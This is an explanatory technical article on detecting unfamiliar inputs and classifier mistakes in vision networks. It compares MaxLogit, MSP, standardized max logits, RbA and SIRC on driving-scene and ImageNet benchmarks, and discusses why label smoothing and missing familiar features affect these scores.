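StreetHazards is a dataset of street scenes rendered in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its anomalies are 250 different object models, including kangaroos, helicopters, bathtubs and pirate ships. These are placed in the scene before it is rendered, so that the lighting is right. Three simulated towns supply 5,125 training images with 12 classes. A fourth town supplies 1,031 validation images without anomalies, and two more supply the 1,500 test images.

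BDD-Anomaly uses real photographs from BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes with 18 classes. It treats motorcycles, trains and bicycles as anomalies, and every image containing one is in the test set. This leaves 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. BDD100K has 10,229 bicycles but only 180 trains, so the results depend mostly on bicycles and motorcycles.

A PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation network, was trained on each dataset, and several scores were compared. The dropout score measures how much the probabilities vary when the network is run repeatedly with random units switched off. The autoencoder score is the error of a separate network trained to reproduce the image. All figures are percentages, and AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve.

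| Test set | Measure | MSP | Dropout | Autoencoder | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | FPR95 | 33.7 | 79.4 | 91.7 | 26.5 |
| | AUROC | 87.7 | 69.9 | 66.1 | 89.3 |
| | AUPR | 6.6 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| BDD-Anomaly | FPR95 | 24.5 | 16.6 | 74.1 | 14.0 |
| | AUROC | 87.7 | 90.8 | 64.0 | 92.6 |
| | AUPR | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

MaxLogit has the best result in every row. Using the probability of the "background" class as the anomaly score gave an AUROC of only 58.6% on StreetHazards, even though that class covers everything outside the other classes and so seems like a natural anomaly detector.

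These figures are probably better than a deployed system would achieve. To save memory, Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure separately for every image and then averaged the results. The FPR95 of 14.0% therefore allows a different threshold for each image, while a car has to use the same threshold for all images.

### Why the precision is so low

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that get flagged. AUPR, which many papers call average precision (AP), averages precision over all levels of recall. A random score has an AUPR equal to the share of anomalous pixels, while its AUROC is 50% whatever that share is.

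On average, anomalies fill 0.83% of a BDD-Anomaly image, or about 7,600 of its 921,600 pixels. A detector with an FPR95 of 14.0% flags about 128,000 ordinary pixels when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones (about 7,300), so only about one in nineteen flagged pixels is anomalous. For half the flagged pixels to be anomalous, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.8%. An AUPR of 5.4% is still six or seven times what random guessing would score.

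*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share of anomalous pixels varies widely between test sets. It is 0.23% in the validation set of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which contains real photographs of small obstacles on roads, and 9.85% in Road Anomaly, which contains 60 web photographs of animals, rocks and other hazards.

*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested MaxLogit on both sets with the same network. Its AUROC was much better on Lost & Found than on the other set (92.0% against 78.0%), but its AP was worse (18.8% against 24.4%). The AP on Lost & Found was still about eighty times what guessing would achieve there, compared with only two and a half times on the other set. AP is useful for comparing two scores on one test set, but comparing it across test sets is misleading.

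### False alarms at boundaries

Many false alarms occur where one familiar class meets another. At the edge between road and sidewalk, for example, the network splits the probability between the two classes, so MSP falls. Hendrycks and colleagues saw such false alarms with both scores, but fewer with MaxLogit. They suggest that as one class's logit falls, the other's becomes the largest, which keeps the maximum steady.

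Here is a made-up example with two classes, where all other logits are low enough to ignore.

| Pixel | Road logit | Sidewalk logit | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Near the edge | 9.5 | 7 | 0.92 | 9.5 |
| On the edge | 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Unknown object | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 4 |

An MSP threshold high enough to flag the unknown object also flags the two edge pixels, while a MaxLogit threshold of 6 flags only the object.

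This works because the sidewalk logit rises well before the road logit drops. If both were 5 at the edge, MSP would still be 0.50, but MaxLogit would fall from 10 to 5, close to the unknown object's 4. The other classes matter too, because in a network with only two classes and logits that sum to zero, both logits would be 0 at the edge and MaxLogit would rank all pixels exactly as MSP does.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer this explanation without testing it, and later work suggests that the takeover is often incomplete. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) say in *RbA* that segmentation networks typically give both classes weak scores at a boundary, so MaxLogit wrongly marks it as an anomaly. Jung and colleagues also show high MaxLogit anomaly scores at boundaries. Plotting both logits along a few lines that cross a boundary would show how complete the takeover is in a particular network.

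### Standardizing by predicted class

Jung and colleagues found that the typical maximum logit depends strongly on the predicted class, so a logit of 8 can be high for one class and low for another. An unknown object labeled as road can score higher than a real train labeled as train. When that happens, no single threshold on the max-logit map can flag the unknown object without also flagging the train.

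Their *standardized max logit* (SML) measures how unusual a pixel's maximum logit is for its predicted class. They run the network on the training images, collect the maximum logits of all pixels it assigns to class $c$, and compute their mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. For a new pixel with predicted class $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$S_{h,w} = \frac{L_{h,w} - \mu_{\hat{y}}}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}}.$$

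Suppose that the maximum logits of road pixels have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, and those of bus pixels have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. A crate that the network labels as road has a maximum logit of 8, and part of a real bus has 6.5, so MaxLogit wrongly ranks the crate as more familiar. The SML scores are −2 for the crate and +0.5 for the bus, which correctly ranks the bus as more familiar.

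SML never changes the ranking of two pixels with the same predicted class, so it is equivalent to giving each class its own max-logit threshold. In the example, a cutoff of −1.5 flags road pixels with a max logit below 9 and bus pixels with one below 4.5. SML stores only two numbers per class, and these are computed using predicted classes, so the training images need no labels.

Two further steps use neighboring pixels. *Boundary suppression* overwrites scores within eight pixels of a change in predicted class with averages of nearby non-boundary scores, working inwards in four passes. *Dilated smoothing* then replaces each score with a weighted average over a 7 × 7 grid of pixels spaced six apart, which removes isolated outliers. The table gives results in percent on the Lost & Found validation set for DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network trained on Cityscapes.

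| Score | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 92.0 | 18.8 | 38.1 |
| SML | 96.5 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| SML + boundary suppression | 96.8 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| SML + smoothing | 96.7 | 36.0 | 15.7 |
| SML + both | 96.9 | 36.6 | 14.5 |

Standardizing accounts for almost all of the drop in false alarms, while the neighborhood steps mainly improve precision. These steps help only after standardizing. When applied to raw maximum logits, they lowered the AP by 1.5 points and raised the FPR95 by 2.6, probably because they average values that aren't comparable across classes.

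Jung and colleagues also measured how the false alarms affect ordinary segmentation. They set each method's threshold to catch 95% of the Lost & Found anomalies and applied it to normal Cityscapes images. The usual accuracy measure, mIoU, is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. mIoU fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with MSP and 26.2% with MaxLogit, either of which would make the network useless for driving. With the full SML method it was 68.7%, though the extra processing raised the time per image from 61 to 75 milliseconds.

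The gain in AP is much smaller on Road Anomaly, where AP rises only from 24.4% to 25.8%, although FPR95 falls from 64.9% to 49.7%. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing can also erase very small obstacles.

The class statistics have to come from the network in use. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) moves its training method between DeepLabv3+ and the transformer SegFormer and reports a fundamental difference between their logit distributions.

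### Networks that predict whole masks

Many newer segmentation networks don't classify pixels one by one. Mask2Former, the usual example, proposes a set of regions and classifies each region as a whole. Region $n$ has a mask $M_n(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 saying how far pixel $x$ belongs to it, and a probability $P_{n,k}$ for each class $k$. The score of class $k$ at a pixel adds up the contributions of all regions:

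$$L_k(x) = \sum_n P_{n,k}\, M_n(x).$$

Papers call $L_k$ a logit and the largest $L_k$ the max logit, but unlike an ordinary logit, $L_k$ is a sum of products of probabilities and can't be negative. This difference is useful because when no region covers a pixel, all its class scores are near zero, which in effect marks the pixel as "none of these".

Nayal and colleagues found that most regions specialize in one class and can usually segment it without help from the others, which makes the network behave like a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers. They propose a score called RbA, for "rejected by all", which adds up the evidence for every class instead of taking the largest:

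$$\text{RbA}(x) = -\sum_k \tanh L_k(x).$$

A high RbA marks an anomaly. The sum helps with pixels that get weak support from several classes, as these invented values show.

| Pixel | Class scores above zero | Largest score | Sum of tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a car | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Edge of the car | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Unclear background | five of 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Unknown object | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

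The unclear background and the unknown object have similar largest scores but very different sums. Summing an ordinary classifier's softmax probabilities would not separate them, because the total is always 1.

A Mask2Former trained only on Cityscapes has an AP of 77.3% on Road Anomaly with MaxLogit and 78.5% with RbA. RbA also lowers the FPR95 from 16.9% to 11.8% on Road Anomaly and from 22.1% to 10.6% on Lost & Found. One table in *RbA* shows a larger lead over MaxLogit, with an AP of 85.4% on Road Anomaly, but that version of the network had extra training on street scenes with pasted objects.

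Changing the network affects results far more than changing the score. On Road Anomaly, MaxLogit's AP was 24.4% with DeepLabv3+ and 77.3% with Mask2Former. Mask prediction doesn't account for the whole gain, because this Mask2Former extracts its features with Swin-B, a transformer, while the DeepLabv3+ used the older ResNet-101. When Nayal and colleagues put a ResNet-101 into Mask2Former, RbA's AP fell to 38.1% and its FPR95 rose to 82.7%. On Lost & Found, RbA with that network does worse than SML with DeepLabv3+ on both measures.

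MSP transfers less easily. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) reports poor results from applying it directly to Mask2Former, and better ones after retraining the network.

### Max-logit scores against current methods

Recent comparisons on camera images often use old results from old networks for logit scores. Xia and colleagues list an AP on Road Anomaly of 60.2% for MSP and 25.8% for SML. The SML figure matches the one from 2021, and MSP had only 20.6% on that same network, so the listed figures don't show that SML is worse than MSP.

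*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) also uses the old SML figure. Its method groups an image's pixels into five clusters by their features and flags a whole cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a maximum logit below 1.5. The best method in its comparison is *OoDDINO* (2025), a multi-stage system that needs extra training. The table combines a selection of the paper's Road Anomaly figures with the MaxLogit and RbA results on Mask2Former, in percent.

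| Method | Extra training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit, DeepLabv3+ | No | 24.4 | 64.9 |
| SML, DeepLabv3+ | No | 25.8 | 49.7 |
| Clusters with low maximum logits | No | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| MaxLogit, Mask2Former | No | 77.3 | 16.9 |
| RbA, Mask2Former | No | 78.5 | 11.8 |
| Distance to nearest training features | No | 85.6 | 9.8 |
| OoDDINO | Yes | 95.2 | 2.1 |

Plain MaxLogit on a good network is a much stronger baseline than the published comparisons suggest, but clearly behind the best methods. Extra training isn't always necessary to beat it. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a method that, without retraining, has an AP of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a larger successor to Road Anomaly. RbA without extra training has an AP of 86.1% and an FPR95 of 15.9% on the same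 track.

Several of the trained methods still use logits. Xia and colleagues build on one that keeps the original network fixed and trains an added module to lower the logsumexp on pasted objects. They noticed that many ordinary background pixels also have a low logsumexp, even though the network gives one class a high probability. Their score therefore takes the entropy, which is low when one class dominates, and subtracts the logsumexp from it. Switching to this score, before they also changed the training loss, raised the AP from 71.0% to 75.5% on Lost & Found but only from 67.7% to 68.3% on Road Anomaly.

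Another approach needs only one logit per pixel. In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) prompt SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, to outline the road, and treat a low road logit as a sign of an obstacle. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, this gives an AP of 51.3%, against 15.7% for MSP (they don't test MaxLogit). On the anomaly track, the AP is 14.6%, barely better than guessing, since 13.8% of those pixels are anomalous. Sidewalks and trees also have low road logits, so the score doesn't distinguish them from unfamiliar objects.

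Good pixel scores don't guarantee usable detections. On a set of obstacle videos, Varghese and colleagues got a pixel-level average precision (AP) of 93.3%. But when they treated each connected patch of flagged pixels as a detected object, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections, was only 2.9%. Most of the patches were tiny fragments. Discarding those raised F1 to 23.0%, and discarding patches at the same depth as the surrounding road, such as manhole covers, raised it to 33.7%.

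Many benchmarks also count only the pixels in the road region. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that this hides false alarms elsewhere that would matter to a system processing the whole frame. Bad weather also makes detection harder. Xia and colleagues collected 468 street images with anomalies, 218 of them taken in rain, snow, fog, darkness and similar conditions. MSP's AP fell from 32.9% in clear weather to 19.3% in bad weather, and their best system's AP fell from 72.5% to 54.7%.

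MaxLogit does much worse on laser scans. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) drove a car with a LiDAR sensor past buckets, chairs and other objects on the road and tested several scores on a mask-predicting network for 3D points. MaxLogit had an AP of 0.95% and an FPR95 of 81.5%. Averaging three separately trained networks gave 5.17% and 58.1%, and RbA did worse than MaxLogit, with 0.81% and 100%.

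AP is low partly because a scan has around 100,000 points, and often only a few dozen belong to an anomaly. MaxLogit found the largest share of the anomalous objects, 26%, but with many false alarms. A more basic problem is that the network often gives high scores to unfamiliar objects. In one scan, it labeled a chair on the road as a vehicle with a high maximum logit, so no threshold could flag the chair without also flagging many ordinary points.

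## Rejecting the classifier's mistakes as well as unfamiliar inputs

A system that names dog breeds should reject a photograph of a kangaroo. It should also reject a photograph of a dog whose breed it would get wrong, even if that breed was in the training data. These aims conflict for the ambiguous dog with logits (9, 8, −8, −9). MaxLogit accepts the photograph as familiar, while MSP flags the one-in-four chance that the predicted breed is wrong.

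*Selective classification* means answering only when the prediction is likely to be right. A threshold on a confidence score determines the *coverage*, which is the share of inputs the system accepts, and the *selective risk*, which is the error rate among them. If a system accepts 600 of 1,000 images and gets 30 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 5%. A stricter threshold lowers the coverage, and it also lowers the risk if mistakes tend to get low scores. The *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage for every threshold. It is often summarized by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. When a test includes unfamiliar inputs, each one the system accepts counts as an error.

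The risk has no natural value at the end of the curve, where the system accepts nothing. *ShiftGuard* (2026) leaves it undefined. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) sets it to zero, which makes a threshold that rejects everything look perfect.

### Novelty scores and mistakes

As Bisgin and colleagues objected, the usual OOD test ignores whether the network classifies the accepted images correctly. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured how much this matters. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes, and it misclassified 19% of its test images. The AUROC for telling these mistakes from correct predictions was 90.4% with MSP and 82.1% with logsumexp, a close relative of MaxLogit.

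Logsumexp does better than MSP in the usual test on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, mostly because it scores the images the network misclassifies as more familiar than MSP does. The two scores separate the wildlife photographs from correctly classified images about equally well (94.1% for logsumexp and 94.2% for MSP). Scoring misclassified images as familiar is correct for novelty detection but harmful for a system that acts on the network's answers.

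Raw MaxLogit has the same weakness. Cattelan and Silva tested it on 84 ImageNet classifiers, and it did not rank mistakes noticeably better than MSP for any of them. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, its AUROC was 78.8%, compared with 86.6% for MSP.

### Dividing the logits by their length

The maximum logit becomes much better at catching mistakes after a simple change. Cattelan and Silva subtract the mean logit $\bar z$ and divide by the length of the resulting vector:

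$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar z}{\lVert z - \bar z \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is the ordinary length, and a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest entries. To choose $p$, they tried a few whole numbers up to 10 on labeled images that the network didn't train on, and kept the value with the lowest AURC. Fewer than 500 images are enough on ImageNet. They also tested a version that divides the normalized logits by a temperature and applies softmax. Without softmax, a temperature would rescale every score equally, so $p$ is the only setting to tune.

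Cattelan and Silva measured the results with a normalized AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. MSP's normalized AURC could be lowered by more than 0.01 in 58 of the 84 networks. MSP did worst on EfficientNet-V2-XL, where normalizing the logits lowered the AURC from 0.44 to 0.17. No MSP threshold brought this network's error rate below 5%, but with the normalized score it could classify 55% of the images with a 2% error rate. On VGG-16, normalization made the ranking slightly worse (0.20 against 0.18), so they recommend keeping MSP unless the tuning images show a clear gain.

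Much of the improvement does not require normalization. The gap between the two largest logits needs no tuning and scored 0.19 on EfficientNet-V2-XL, compared with 0.20 for MSP with a tuned temperature. The best temperatures for rejecting mistakes were generally below 1, whereas a higher temperature is worth trying for unfamiliar inputs, so a single temperature may not suit both tasks.

Cattelan and Silva found that the problem was underconfidence. They had first suspected that the networks were overconfident on some inputs and that dividing the logits by their length would correct this, but in their experiments the networks with the most confident probabilities tended to rank their mistakes best. Underconfidence is a problem particularly when a network gives too much probability to very unlikely classes. In this made-up example with a thousand classes, all the logits except the top two are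 0.

| Image | Top two logits | MSP | MSP at temperature 0.5 | MaxLogit | Normalized, $p = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 7, 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous | 9, 8 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 9 | 0.89 |

MSP ranks the ambiguous image higher because the 998 unlikely classes together receive almost half the clear image's probability. Each adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator but almost nothing to the $p$-norm. In EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower contribute twice as much as the second-ranked class to that denominator, but only 2% as much in the normalized score.

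The example also shows why the length of the logit vector can help detect unfamiliar inputs without helping to detect mistakes. The ambiguous image has the longer vector because it contains strong evidence for two classes. Strong evidence for any class suggests that an input is familiar, but whether the answer is right depends on how far the top logit exceeds the others. Dividing the logits by the vector's length leaves only their relative sizes.

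This normalization also discards evidence of novelty. With $p = 4$, the unfamiliar image with logits (4, 0, −2, −2) scores 0.97 and the ambiguous dog scores 0.74. Like MSP, the normalized score wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image above the dog, so relying on it alone is risky when unfamiliar inputs are common.

### How label smoothing spoils the ranking

Many of the networks whose MSP scores ranked predictions poorly were trained with label smoothing. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) isolated its effect by training ImageNet and Cityscapes networks that differed only in the smoothing strength $\varepsilon$. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy, but it consistently made MSP worse at rejecting mistakes. On ImageNet, none of the smoothed networks could accept more than a tiny share of the images while keeping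 the error rate on them at 1%.

The cause lies in how smoothing changes the gradient of the loss. Let $P_{\text{err}}$ be the true probability that the predicted class is wrong, and $K$ the number of classes. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds

$$\varepsilon(1 - P_{\text{err}}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

to the derivative of the loss with respect to the largest logit. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a positive addition pushes that logit down. With a strength of 0.1 and a thousand classes, the addition is about 0.1 if the prediction is certainly right, 0.05 if it is as likely wrong as right, and almost zero if it is certainly wrong. Smoothing therefore holds down the maximum logit most on the inputs that deserve the most confidence.

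Label smoothing would leave the ranking intact if the network fitted the smoothed labels perfectly, because smoothing lowers high probabilities without changing their order. But real networks fit some inputs better than others. Two images can get the same MSP even though one prediction is much more likely to be wrong, and smoothing then pushes down the prediction more likely to be correct more strongly.

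The gradient only describes a pressure during training, but measurements on the trained ResNet-50 agree with it. At the same MSP, the network trained with label smoothing had higher maximum logits on its mistakes than on its correct predictions, while the network trained with ordinary labels had similar maximum logits on both.

Label smoothing did more harm on images that the network fitted poorly. Xia and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. With ordinary labels, 1.2% of the accepted photographs and 6.4% of the accepted sketches were misclassified. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, these error rates rose to 2.3% and 17.8%.

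Post-hoc normalization largely fixes this. If the top two logits rise from 10 and 6 to 14 and 10 while the rest stay near 0, their gap is still 4, but the runner-up grows from 60% to 71% of the top logit, so the normalized score falls. This is the right correction for a network whose mistakes have unusually high logits. Normalization did little for networks trained with ordinary labels, where the maximum logit gave no information about errors beyond what the MSP already provided.

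### Combining confidence with a novelty score

Neither MSP nor a novelty score is enough when mistakes and unfamiliar inputs arrive together. Xia and Bouganis combine them in a method called SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination:

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right).$$

$S_1$ is a softmax confidence score such as MSP, and $S_1^{\max}$ is its highest possible value, which is 1 for MSP. $S_2$ is a second score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. For $S_2$, the method uses either the feature norm (here the sum of the absolute feature values) or the negative of the *residual*, which is the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. The method sets $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on familiar data, so it needs no unfamiliar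 images.

Suppose an image has an MSP of 0.95. If its feature norm is average, the second factor is 1.05 and has little effect. If the norm is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4, and the image ranks level with one that has an average norm and an MSP of only 0.60. The second score has a large effect only when it is unusually low. If the MSP rounds to 1, $C$ becomes zero, the highest possible score, whatever the feature norm. Adding up the probabilities of the other classes gives a more accurate value for $1 - \text{MSP}$.

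The table shows results for the ResNet-50, averaged over nine collections of unfamiliar images. The middle columns give the percentages of mistakes and of unfamiliar images that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of correct predictions. The last three columns give the number of bad answers per 1,000 inputs when 1%, 10% or 50% of inputs are unfamiliar, calculated from the middle columns and the 19% error rate.

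| Score | Mistakes accepted | Unfamiliar accepted | Bad answers, 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1 | 43.3 | 102 | 132 | 266 |
| Logsumexp | 69.8 | 35.3 | 135 | 155 | 243 |
| SIRC, MSP and norm | 52.7 | 40.3 | 103 | 130 | 252 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 52.1 | 35.0 | 102 | 124 | 224 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0 | 30.1 | 105 | 122 | 202 |

Logsumexp beats MSP only when more than about 30% of the inputs are unfamiliar, assuming that both kinds of bad answer count equally. The combinations do at least about as well as MSP at every mix shown. They are also fairly safe when the second score fails. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone had an AUROC of 38%, worse than guessing, yet adding it to the entropy increased the share of accepted frames by less than one percentage point. The gains disappear on the hardest collection, which contains ImageNet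 classes similar to the training classes, where MSP and its combination with the norm both accept 60% of the unfamiliar images.

SIRC's formula is a heuristic. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that an optimal rule adds two quantities:

$$s(x) = r(x) + \lambda\, g(x),$$

and rejects inputs for which the sum is too high. Here $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier is wrong if the input is familiar, and $g(x)$ is how much more probable the input is under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one. The weight $\lambda$ depends on the relative cost of the two errors and the share of familiar inputs that the system has to accept. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also derives an optimal rule from the highest class probability and a density ratio.

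The ambiguous dog has a high $r$ and the unfamiliar image would have a high $g$, so this rule can reject both. However, $g$ is hard to estimate. Franc and colleagues also proved that no method using only familiar data can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. SIRC works when unfamiliar inputs have low norms or large residuals, as many do.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

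MSP is optimal for rejecting mistakes if the probabilities are accurate. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, proved that the gap between the two largest logits is then optimal too, provided that all classes but the top two have negligible probability. In their experiments this gap generally did better than MSP, possibly because its ranking doesn't depend on the temperature. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) adds that better estimates of the true class probabilities tend to improve MSP's ranking.

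*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that logsumexp barely reduced selective risk for text classifiers when the unfamiliar text closely resembled the familiar text.

Li and colleagues asked whether two thresholds work better than one. Their system accepts an input only if its MSP and a novelty score are both high enough. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The mixtures differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

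| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| MaxLogit | 204 | 346 | 303 | 157 |
| SIRC, MSP and norm | 199 | 355 | 245 | 102 |
| MSP and MaxLogit, two thresholds | 198 | 343 | 241 | 98 |
| MSP and distance to training features, two thresholds | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |

MaxLogit helps with far-OOD images on CIFAR-100, but with DeiT on ImageNet it is much worse than MSP and useless as a second threshold. This may be because DeiT is usually trained with label smoothing and mixup. SIRC also does slightly worse than MSP on DeiT, so its good results on convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. Distance to the training features helps on both networks.

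The results for two thresholds are optimistic because Li and colleagues pick the best pair at each coverage level using the test images, so adding a second score can't make the result worse. In a more realistic test, they chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then applied them to handwritten digits. The F1 score (which balances wrongly accepted inputs against correct answers lost) was 24.4% with MSP, 24.9% with a novelty score, and 26.0% with both. Thresholds chosen on the digits themselves would have given 31.9% with both, so tuning on different unfamiliar images lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

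### Choosing one score or two

The choice of score depends on how often the classifier is wrong, how many unfamiliar inputs it receives, and how harmful each kind of bad answer is.

1. Collect a few thousand labeled familiar inputs that the network didn't train on, and at least a few hundred unfamiliar ones of the kind expected in use. Split both sets, so that one half serves for tuning and the other for testing.
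2. Using only the familiar inputs, compare MSP, the gap between the top two logits, and the normalized maximum logit. Keep MSP unless another score has a clearly lower AURC. The normalized score is the likeliest winner if training included label smoothing.
3. Add MaxLogit and a SIRC combination to the candidates. SIRC accepts any bounded confidence score, so the normalized maximum logit could replace MSP in it, but Xia and Bouganis did not test that version.
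4. For each candidate, set the threshold to accept the required share of correct predictions. Measure the share of mistakes accepted, $m$, and the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, $o$. With a classifier error rate $e$, an unfamiliar share $u$, and a cost $c$ for answering an unfamiliar input relative to an ordinary mistake, the expected cost per input is

$$(1-u)\,e\,m + c\,u\,o.$$

5. Choose the candidate with the lowest cost. If $u$ is unknown, repeat the calculation for values such as 1%, 10% and 50%, and prefer a score that does reasonably well throughout. MaxLogit is most likely to win when the classifier rarely errs or when unfamiliar inputs are common and costly. MSP or the normalized score is the better bet when nearly all inputs are familiar.
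6. Use two thresholds only if the pair also wins on a type of unfamiliar input that played no part in the tuning.
7. After deployment, record the inputs and check whether the mix has changed. Franc and colleagues show how to use such records without labeling them, by training a second classifier to distinguish them from the original training data. Its output provides an estimate of $g(x)$, which can replace the feature norm or residual as the novelty score.

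## Finding out what lowers the maximum logit

An unfamiliar image could lower the maximum logit because the network responds to something new in it, or because the network detects fewer of the features it learned in training. Dietterich and Guyer argue for the second explanation with their *Familiarity Hypothesis*, which is that the max-logit score works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features. If they are right, the score should raise false alarms when something hides a familiar object, and it should miss new objects that share features with familiar ones.

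In ordinary outlier detection on a table of flower measurements, an iris with unusually short petals stands out because petal length is one of the columns. An image classifier, by contrast, learns its own measurements. Training favors those that separate the training classes, so a new kind of object may not stand out on any of them. Dietterich and Guyer compare this with a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

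### How features add up to a logit

The logit for class $k$ is a bias plus a sum of products $w_{k,j}h_j$, where $h_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $w_{k,j}$ is that feature's weight for the class. Each product is the feature's *contribution* to the logit. In a network trained to classify only animals, a photograph of a dog activates many features with positive weights for "dog". A photograph of a football activates few features with large positive weights for any class, so no class gets a high logit.

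However, some features respond when a pattern is missing, and many weights are negative, so Dietterich and Guyer distinguish four types of feature. In this made-up example, a network labels a picture of a dog on a lawn "dog", then gives the same label to a picture of a football on a lawn.

| Type | Example | Weight for "dog" | Activation, dog | Activation, football | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
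| Positive presence | Snout | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Negative absence | Smooth surface | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Negative presence | Whiskers | −0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Positive absence | Unbroken lawn | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

"Presence" and "absence" describe how a feature's activation changes when the dog disappears, and "positive" and "negative" describe its weight. The logit falls from 5.5 to 1.0. The changes in the snout and smooth-surface features lower it, while the changes in the other two raise it slightly. More exactly, the hypothesis is that positive presence and negative absence features cause most of the change in the maximum logit.

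These types depend on the weights summing to about zero over the classes, as they do in these networks. Adding the same amount to every class's weight could turn a negative weight into a positive one.

### Counting active features and blurring objects

Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, an image from a known class activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, compared with about 6 for an image from a new class. Images from known classes activated more features at all but the lowest thresholds.

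These counts don't show whether the missing features describe the object or its background. To find out, the researchers used PASCAL VOC, whose labels include the outline of each object, and added about 295,000 ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object for training. Eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, were known, and seven, including cats, cars and buses, were new. The researchers copied each test photograph of a known class and strongly blurred only the object in the copy. A feature counts as a presence feature for a class if blurring lowers its average activation on that class by more than 0.02, and as an absence feature if blurring raises it by more than 0.02. Other features are neutral.

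They then examined 857 unblurred photographs of new classes. For each photograph and feature type, they measured how far the contributions to the predicted class fell short of that class's averages. Image 838 had the lowest maximum logit. Positive presence features accounted for 6.232 of its shortfall, negative absence features for 1.114, negative presence features for 0.130, and positive absence features for 0.050. The first two types made up 98% of the combined shortfall.

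Image 838 is an extreme case, but positive presence features also explained nearly all the variation in the score across the 857 photographs. The shortfall was negative for the new objects with the highest maximum logits. These objects activated the positive presence features more strongly than an average image of the predicted class, so the score fails to detect them.

The blurring test leaves the object's outline intact, so a feature that responds only to the outline seems unrelated to the object. The test may also show no net change for a feature that responds to one pattern's presence and another's absence. Dietterich and Guyer acknowledge both problems.

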